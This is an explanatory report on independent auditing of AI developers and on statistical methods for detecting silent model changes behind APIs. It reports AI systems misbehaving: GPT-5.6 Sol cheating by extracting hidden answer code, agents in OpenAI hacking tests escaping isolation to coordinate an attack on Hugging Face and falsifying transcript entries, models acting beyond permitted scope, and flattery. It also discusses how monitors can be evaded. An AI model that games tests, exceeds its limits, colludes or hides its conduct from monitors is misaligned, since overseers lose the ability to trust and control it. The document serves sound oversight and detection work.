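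METR is now fairly well funded for its field. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its recent work shows what a capable auditor can and still cannot do with money and a cooperative developer.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a second version it called "railfree", the raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about its safety practices.

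METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
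|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals relied partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could also catch worse conduct. It added that a better-behaved successor might be more worrying, because it could have learned to evade detection. Distinguishing real improvement from evasion would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which pre-release tests do not provide.

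METR did its evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

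### Six days at OpenAI

A month later, METR had a real incident to investigate. In July 2026 OpenAI was running hacking tests on AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This was an alignment failure because agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway.

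Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in July for such inquiries, and OpenAI requested the seventh. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry could cover, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

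The agreement excluded some of the questions that matter most to anyone who builds on OpenAI's models. METR could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were.

METR was never able to query the model behind most of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this internal model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore had to work from records and could not change a prompt to test whether the agents would behave differently.

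METR got better records with each visit. It was originally going to spend two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR described the limits of this selection in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript each came from. It concluded that the data contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. Without this check, readers would have had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the selection was fair.

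Even this limited evidence was hard to analyze because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The team relied on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. They also missed a large part of the data for one draft chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

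An auditor who uses the suspect model as an assistant may miss the same problems the model misses, so the audit can fail where the model does. A model from another developer would be a useful check, although it might make some of the same factual errors.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR also disclosed that, although no contract required it, its staff's judgement in drafting and editing was affected by the concern that a harsh account might discourage developers from inviting investigators after the next incident. The staff still stood by their conclusions. The account of what the agents did, which rests on a large body of records, is probably more reliable than its tone towards OpenAI.

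### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They were investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not misconduct by its models. During their stay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR was starting to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff got company equipment and workspace.

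METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers advance. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Readers therefore have to accept METR's interpretation without seeing the alternatives.

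A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic to explain the removals from METR's report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White declined to give the committee the full version or the missing information. She conceded that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

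In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole text. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own internal report.

| METR's work in 2026 | Evidence available to METR | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
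|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its reasoning, written answers | Approval of the text | METR reports no change to its conclusions |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | Removal of non-public information | Some figures and quotations |
| Misalignment review, October | One internal report | Veto over publication | Nothing |
| Research speed, November | Internal data, about fifteen interviews | Removal of non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

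In these four cases, the public tended to see less of METR's evidence when METR had better access. Four cases on different subjects cannot establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because an auditor given only one document will see little confidential information. Deeper access gives the auditor more information but does not necessarily let anyone else check the auditor's work.

### Is a willing auditor an independent one?

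Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, it is too close to the people it examines, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that the independence rules for accountants would generally disqualify someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

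METR does not take payment from the companies for these assessments, although it accepts free use of their models. It has also published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

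These findings count against the suspicion that METR tells its hosts what they want to hear, but they do not answer the complaint that it lacks authority. METR could not have entered OpenAI's offices without an invitation, chosen the dates of the inquiry or compelled anyone to answer. Its candour would be of no use if a developer with something serious to hide declined the next visit.

Later agreements address part of this problem. In November OpenAI signed terms with METR, Apollo, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study models' behaviour and internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's conditions, which let OpenAI remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI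 formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Still, METR is to examine saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If that happens, outsiders will have, for the first time in these cases, the kind of material they need to trace a bad behavior back to the rewards that produced it.

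### The developers' case

Theft is the developers' strongest reason for refusing access to weights. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it without the developer's monitoring, and nobody can recall the copy. Giving an outsider access gives thieves another person to bribe and another computer to break into. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit, and that others systematically probed its systems in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses.

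Lesser access also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. An auditor who finds a classifier's weaknesses also learns how to get past it, and one with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to plan a real attack. Auditors who serve several developers may unintentionally pass ideas between them. Anthropic gives a safety reason as well as a commercial one for keeping such methods private. If AI is already advancing dangerously fast, publishing methods that speed it up would make matters worse.

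Testing can itself do harm. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two cases in which models acted on real outside systems during tests by other organisations. In the first, the AI Security Institute had given models internet access and switched off classifiers to measure the models' full hacking ability. The institute identified 19 events outside the permitted scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved one or more models from another developer. In the second, a faulty set-up in a test by the security company Irregular gave OpenAI's models unintended internet access. One model attacked a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

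These cases are good reasons to strictly control hacking tests on models with reduced safeguards. They are weaker reasons to keep outsiders away, because the much larger attack on Hugging Face began in tests that OpenAI ran itself. They also have little relevance to an audit for flattery, which doesn't require internet access or removing the model's safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of the risks with methods from other industries. An auditor can work in a supervised room on the developer's premises, using a temporary account that logs every action. The developer can also provide an interface for running experiments on the model's internal activity without releasing the weights. More ambitious methods would let an auditor compute on secret data without seeing it, but these are not yet efficient enough for the largest models. Supervision also takes skilled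 staff, whom a developer may be unable to spare during an incident.

### What developers withhold and what nobody can provide

Security does not explain all of the secrecy. A developer can state which snapshot it evaluated without revealing any weights, and Anthropic has shown that this is practical. Three of the nine developers on the scorecard allow independent benchmarking in their terms. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, publishes the numerical precision it uses to run each one, while six other hosts do not.

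Replicate, another host, identifies each deployed model by a content hash, a short code computed from the model's files. If anyone alters the files, the code changes, so an auditor can record the code and later ask for the same version. The auditor still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the code. A closed developer could offer the same service without showing anyone the files, though the hash would also have to cover the system prompt, classifiers and routing, which affect behaviour just as much.

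Auditors would face other limits even if a developer gave them full access. They could not rule out a missed failure, however many tests a model passed, or be sure that the model behaves the same when it does not suspect a test. People cannot read thousands of transcripts of several million tokens each, so they will depend on other models whose judgement they cannot fully check. Some evidence may also be unreliable before an auditor sees it. In the Hugging Face inquiry, agents had falsified small entries in over 7% of the transcripts.

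Some access falls between these because it is possible but expensive, such as white-box study in a secure room, several months of an expert team's time, or a second training run without a suspect reward. Developers could provide it for a few models a year, but hardly for every update to every classifier. A deployer probably couldn't buy it at any price. On its own, a deployer can send the model the same questions every week and test statistically whether the answers have changed.

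## What outsiders can detect through the API

Language models rarely word an answer the same way twice, so a different answer to the same question does not necessarily indicate a change. To detect one, a deployer needs to collect many answers on each of two dates and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities. If that is very unlikely, something behind the API has changed.

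### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly said whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
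| Wrote code that passed once extra text was gone | 52% | 70% |
| Answered sensitive questions | 21% | 5% |
| Answered opinion questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Gave correct answers on a medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The researchers also measured how much of the change could be chance by asking each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion questions twice. The March version's answers differed on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed.

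In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed with the many readers who had concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt). Developers often adjust behaviour after pretraining, and a model can keep an ability even if the old prompt no longer brings it out. The code results fit this account. In June, GPT-4's code was more often correct, but it no longer ran as delivered because the model put formatting marks around it.

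The dispute over prime numbers is harder to settle. Chen and colleagues first tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so neither version was checking the numbers. The figures in the table come from a later test with equal numbers of primes and composites, in which the March version still did much better. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most random composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that recognised these easy composites and answered "prime" for everything else would do well on Chen and colleagues' set but badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

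James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. But a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model has lost no ability. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, it followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because it had started to capitalise the word. A program that looks for the exact lowercase answer would have stopped working.

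Averages can also hide changes. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had openly dated, so they did not detect a silent update. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a case closer to a silent update. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

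### Do two sets of answers match?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a formal test that works on free text and does not require a correct answer. Suppose a deployer collects answers to the same prompts in January and March. It measures the similarity of two answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character, and then calculates

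D = (average similarity within January) + (average similarity within March) − 2 × (average similarity between January and March)

If nothing has changed, a January answer should resemble a March answer as much as it resembles another January answer, and D will be close to zero. The deployer can use a permutation test to find out whether D is larger than chance would produce. This involves repeatedly splitting all the answers at random into two groups and recalculating D. If only 1% of the splits give a D at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

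In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had altered a model, for example by storing its weights less precisely. The researchers set the false alarm rate at 5%.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one host) that served Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as a different model's answers would have. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, a host whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and said they had shared nothing with any host before publication.

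Gao and colleagues could run the original model as a reference because Meta publishes its weights. A deployer of a closed model can usually compare new answers only with those it saved earlier.

When a reseller offers a closed model, outsiders can use the developer's own API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. Passing the test would not prove a reseller honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

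### Tracking the probabilities behind one word

Running such a test every hour is expensive, because each round requires hundreds of answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method, which uses the log-probabilities that some APIs return for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability. It is 0 if the token is certain and more negative the less likely the token is. With these values, one request yields up to 20 precise numbers instead of a single word.

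Their monitor sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The log-probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, because the host processes many customers' requests together and on different machines. The monitor therefore takes an average for each token over 24 hourly requests and compares it with the average over the 24 before. If a token is missing from a reply, the monitor assigns it the lowest value in that reply. The test statistic is the average gap across the n tokens that appeared:

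S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here a₁ is the first token's average log-probability in the earlier period, b₁ is its average in the later one, and so on. These invented numbers show the calculation for three tokens:

| Token | Earlier period | Later period, same model | Later period, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.5 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| "It" | −2.0 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
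| "X" | −3.5 | −3.4 | −5.0 |
| S | – | 0.10 | 1.53 |

The monitor raises an alarm only if S passes two thresholds. S must be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which prevents constant alarms from an endpoint that always fluctuates. It must also exceed 1.0, meaning a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. If S has recently averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the first threshold is 0.34, and a value of 1.53 passes both.

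Outsiders can test whether a model has changed how it answers customers by sending it a single letter as a prompt. This works because training usually adjusts weights throughout a model, which also affects its answers to unrelated prompts. For example, Gao and colleagues found that training a Llama model on computer code changed how it continued paragraphs from Wikipedia.

Chauvin and colleagues compared their method with two others on 290 altered versions of five small open models. For the live cost comparison, they assumed hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

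| Method | Accuracy (AUC) | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Quiz of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

AUC is the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The first two intervals overlap, so the algebra quiz may be nearly as accurate overall as log-probability tracking, but it costs more than 2,000 times as much. Log-probability tracking was also much better at detecting very small changes, including a single step of further training. All three methods had trouble detecting training that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

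The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or slightly fewer than one per endpoint per year. Only three of the 37 involved closed models, with none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on xAI's 14.

These changes are only suspected because the researchers had no record of what the providers had done. When they asked some providers about earlier cases in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

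OpenAI's clean record is hard to reconcile with the "system fingerprints" in its older API, which label each reply with a code for the set-up that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months in 2026, always sending the same prompt with the same settings. They found between 37 and 223 different codes for each model name, including names that refer to dated snapshots. The August 2024 GPT-4o snapshot had 129, although Chauvin and colleagues had seen no change in it between June and December 2025.

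Most of the codes may reflect routine differences between machines that barely affect the answers, or the strict alarm may have missed small changes. The two studies also cover different periods. A deployer that treated every new code as a new model would get constant alarms. OpenAI is also retiring the field.

Few deployers can currently use log-probability tracking. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also made each check more expensive for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter by requiring at least 16 tokens of output. It did not add this requirement to its own API.

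### Watching a model that is nearly undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting changes in models behind APIs that return only text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely.

Such prompts are sensitive because of a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses. A model gives each token a score. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and the first leads the second by d, the chance of choosing the first at temperature T is

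1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

If the two tokens' scores are tied, each has a 50% chance of being chosen at any temperature. Suppose an update raises the first token's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, its chance rises to 51.2%, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a handful of requests will show that the second token has nearly disappeared. If the first token's score had already been 2 higher before the update, the model would have chosen it almost every time at 0.01 both before and after, and the test would not have detected the update.

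Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round the scores, and small variations between requests can change which token scores highest when the scores are close. To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the same token, and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then sends five of those prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer appears. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt, or 15 in all.

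On an enlarged version of the earlier benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best rival text-only method, a version of model equality testing, reached 0.88 at $67 a year. On the cheaper endpoints the researchers monitored, hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $0.52 a year, and finding the border inputs cost less than a cent.

Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model. Most of the others have no such confirmation.

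It is uncertain how well B3IT would work on the closed models that most businesses use. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tested, but they had chosen endpoints that cost no more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, far less than GPT-4.1. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, as many closed models' APIs do, because the tester could not see the first token the model wrote.

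### What an alarm leaves open

A monitor can detect that an API's answers have changed, but the cause may have nothing to do with the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies. In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware provider.

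A deployer can narrow down the cause of a change in a model's answers by testing the same model at a second host. If only one host's answers change, that host's machines or software are the most likely cause. If both change at about the same time, the developer has probably released an update. Since few developers publish enough to identify the version behind a reply, the deployer may be unable to learn more.

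An alarm also doesn't show whether the model now behaves worse. If OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had reached an API, a sensitive monitor could have detected it within a day or so. It would probably have raised the same alarm a few days later, when OpenAI restored the better version.

To find out whether a model's behaviour has changed, the tester has to choose a specific behaviour, such as toxicity, and score it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) does this with a test that works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the old and new models' answers will get different scores. If the behaviour has not shifted, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check after every batch of answers, and stop and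 report a shift as soon as the stake reaches $20, without raising the risk of a false alarm. The tester can also set a tolerance so that trivial shifts do not count.

The test usually needed a few hundred to a few thousand answers to recognise models that the researchers had deliberately made more toxic. It also needs a reliable way to score each answer, and Richter and colleagues point out that nobody has a good way to score some serious failures, such as deception.

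Test settings can also hide a change in a model's behaviour. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured how far they shifted towards self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved normally until 90% of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A deployer that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could release behaviour that it has never tested. In a preliminary run, Kaplan also found that an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

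Changes that affect only rare situations are the hardest to find. Log-probability tracking would miss a new classifier for questions about biology, because the classifier would leave the reply to the letter "x" unchanged. It would also miss an instruction that takes effect only when a customer mentions a certain product. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for such isolated changes either.

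A provider could hide a change by recognising the monitor's prompts and answering them as the old model would have. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some test prompts and keeping others secret. If the answers change only on the secret prompts, the provider may have adapted to the public ones. This makes cheating riskier, but it cannot prove that the model is the same.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

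Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly promises a refund once in every 1,000 requests. Like an auditor looking for an equally rare failure, the shop needs about 3,000 test requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

One false promise shows that the fault exists, but the old version of the model may have had it too. Finding out whether an update made the fault more common takes far more tests. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the shop needs about 23,500 requests before the update and the same number after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

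The requests themselves are affordable. Chauvin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs about 0.4 cents, so the shop would pay about $12 for 3,000 requests and $183 for the full comparison.

Checking the replies is harder. If the shop uses another model as a judge and the judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies, it will flag about 30 good replies in 3,000 requests, along with perhaps three real failures. A person can read those 33 replies in an afternoon, but the shop cannot treat the share of flagged replies as the failure rate.

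The shop can avoid most of this testing if it knows which kind of conversation triggers the failure. If the chatbot gives in to 5% of customers who insist on a refund, 59 test conversations with insistent customers give the same 95% chance of catching the failure. This works only for failures the shop has already thought of.

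## Ways to reduce the risk, and their limits

A deployer can reduce the risk by controlling when it receives a model update and testing the new version before customers use it. If it discovers a change only after the update has reached customers, it can do little except limit the damage.

### Choosing when to update

A deployer that names a fixed snapshot instead of an alias can choose when to change versions, until the developer retires the snapshot. But only five of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined document a version that customers can pin. A deployer that pins a version also misses the developer's later fixes, and eventually has to move to a new one anyway.

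When a provider withdraws a model, users can sometimes delay switching to another one by changing hosts. Cohere withdrew one of its Command R models from its own API in September 2025, while Amazon's Bedrock platform kept offering it until August 2026.

Pinning a model version can also protect other deployers. If a thousand deployers adopt a new version in different months, the first few may discover a fault while most of the others still run the old version. But this only helps the others if the early adopters warn them, which they have little reason to do.

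### Testing an update before accepting it

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how a deployer could control model updates as it controls other changes to its software. The deployer first writes a production contract, which lists the behaviour its product needs and sets a measurable threshold for each item. It then sorts its test prompts into groups by the kind of damage a failure would do, and runs every prompt several times. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract and holds back the update for review if any group falls short.

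In one example of a gate for new model versions, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, format its data correctly every time and commit no security violations. The gate scores each group of tests separately because a new version can be better on average but worse at the one task a business relies on.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand on seven Claude models, running 25 programming prompts three to five times each. Results were stable across the models for database and login code but varied for structured data. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, another wrapped its output in extra data, and two failed a task that required processing a list of items. Any of these could break a product that had worked with an earlier model.

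The trial shows that such tests can find faults, but not how often a gate would make the right decision. Some comparisons were between large and small models, a switch few deployers would treat as a routine update. One function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues take this as a hint that the model had changed without notice, but ordinary variation between answers could also explain it. They used Anthropic's web interface, which does not identify the exact version.

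None of the prompts tested for flattery, but a contract could require such a test. The shop might require its chatbot to keep to the 30-day rule with at least 99% of customers who insist on a longer period. About 300 test conversations without a lapse would show this with 95% confidence. The model fees would cost a dollar or two, and someone would need to check the replies.

Setting thresholds is harder, and Chishti and colleagues have no principled method for it. If a gate runs 20 groups of tests, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, and any alarm blocks the update, it would block 64% of updates that had changed nothing (1 − 0.95²⁰). Staff who see that many false alarms will probably start to approve updates without investigating the alarms.

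A gate also depends on the deployer being able to hold back a change. When a developer changes the classifiers or serving software around a pinned snapshot, the deployer can test only after the change has taken effect. If those tests find a problem, the deployer needs another model to switch to.

### A second developer's model

A backup model from another developer works best when the failure comes from one company's decision, such as a new reward signal, a careless prompt edit or a sudden loss of access. It also helps with failures that seem specific to one developer's models, such as when Claude models acting as judges gave false labels to protect refusals.

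Switching to another model helps much less when both models fail on the same requests, as models from four developers did in the simulated fraud. The same is true if a customer's message would sway almost any model, or if both models learned a habit from the same teacher model. This evidence comes from exams and simulations, and businesses that switch models in a real emergency might get better or worse results.

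To keep a backup model, the deployer has to maintain a second supplier contract, and also a separate system prompt and set of test results, because instructions written for one model may not suit another. A backup last tested a year ago may have changed since then.

A deployer that pays for a backup model can also use it before anything goes wrong. It could send 1% of its conversations to both models and have a person read the cases where they disagree. For a chatbot with 10,000 conversations a day, the backup would process 100 of them, and the person would read perhaps a handful. Disagreements should become more frequent if an update makes the main model more flattering. The check will miss the problem if both models flatter the same customers, because their answers will match.

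A backup model protects a single deployer better than it protects a whole market. If most banks use the same developer's model and keep the same backup, a failure at that developer will make them all switch to the backup at once. The backup's developer may not have enough computing capacity for them all, and any fault in the backup model will then affect most banks.

### Training models to fail differently

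A developer could instead try to make its own models less alike. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether one dataset can yield several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. Their theory covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether each of several banks should offer someone a loan.

Separate data for each model is the safest choice. If a model trained on a fresh sample has probability q of misjudging a certain applicant, then t models trained on t separate samples will all misjudge that applicant with probability

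qᵗ

With q = 10% and three models, this is 0.1%. But it takes three times as much data.

Training several times on the same data is cheaper, because the runs differ only in random choices such as the starting weights. Another run may avoid an error caused by an unlucky random choice. But if the data lack any example of people like the applicant, every run is likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group of reliable borrowers whom a model can recognise only from examples. A sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including no one from this group (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 people and 0.7% with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can avoid this need for more data. To bring the chance of a joint failure below γ, a developer may need to multiply its data by a factor that grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

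Cohen and colleagues also found that rerunning works well when the training method is replicable, meaning that, given the same random choices, it nearly always produces the same model from two different samples. Its errors then depend mostly on the random choices and hardly at all on the sample, so new random choices give the applicant a new chance. The probability that all the models fail falls exponentially as their number grows. They recommend this approach only to developers who need replicability for other reasons. A developer who cares only about the average rate of joint failure can split the data in half and train one model on each half.

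The theory deals with settings very different from large language models. It also assumes that the labels in the training data are correct. If human raters prefer flattering answers, the labels themselves are faulty, and models trained on separate halves of the ratings will both learn to flatter. To avoid that, the developer would have to change what it rewards.

### Slower releases and tests that can stop them

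In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and expands the release only if nothing goes wrong. If OpenAI had given the April 2025 version of GPT-4o to 1% of users for a week, the model would have flattered about a hundredth as many people, but OpenAI would also have received about a hundredth as many complaints. OpenAI did try the version on a small group first, and the group's ratings looked good. Staging limits the damage from a fault that someone notices, but it doesn't help if the developer is measuring the wrong thing.

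Tests that can block a launch address that weakness, but only if someone has written the right test. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, even when its A/B tests looked good. Keeping that promise means delaying a product while competitors release theirs, and customers cannot see how often the company keeps it.

Giving advance notice of model changes takes fewer resources. It gives deployers time to run their own tests and helps them find the cause when answers change. Eight of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish release notes, but these cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Only two publish the notes in a machine-readable format. None of the seven that run both an API and a chatbot says which dated snapshot the chatbot is using.

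### Proving which model answered

A customer who reads a safety evaluation has to trust that the developer is serving the model it evaluated. Cryptography could replace some of that trust. The developer would first publish a commitment, which is a code computed from the model's files, similar to Replicate's content hashes. It would then have to show that the files producing each answer match that code.

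A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip can compute the code for the model it has loaded and sign it with a key built into the hardware, and the customer can check the signature. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than protected hardware. It lets a developer prove that an answer came from the committed model without revealing anything else about the model.

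| Method | What an outsider has to trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Code published by the host | The host | In commercial use at Replicate |
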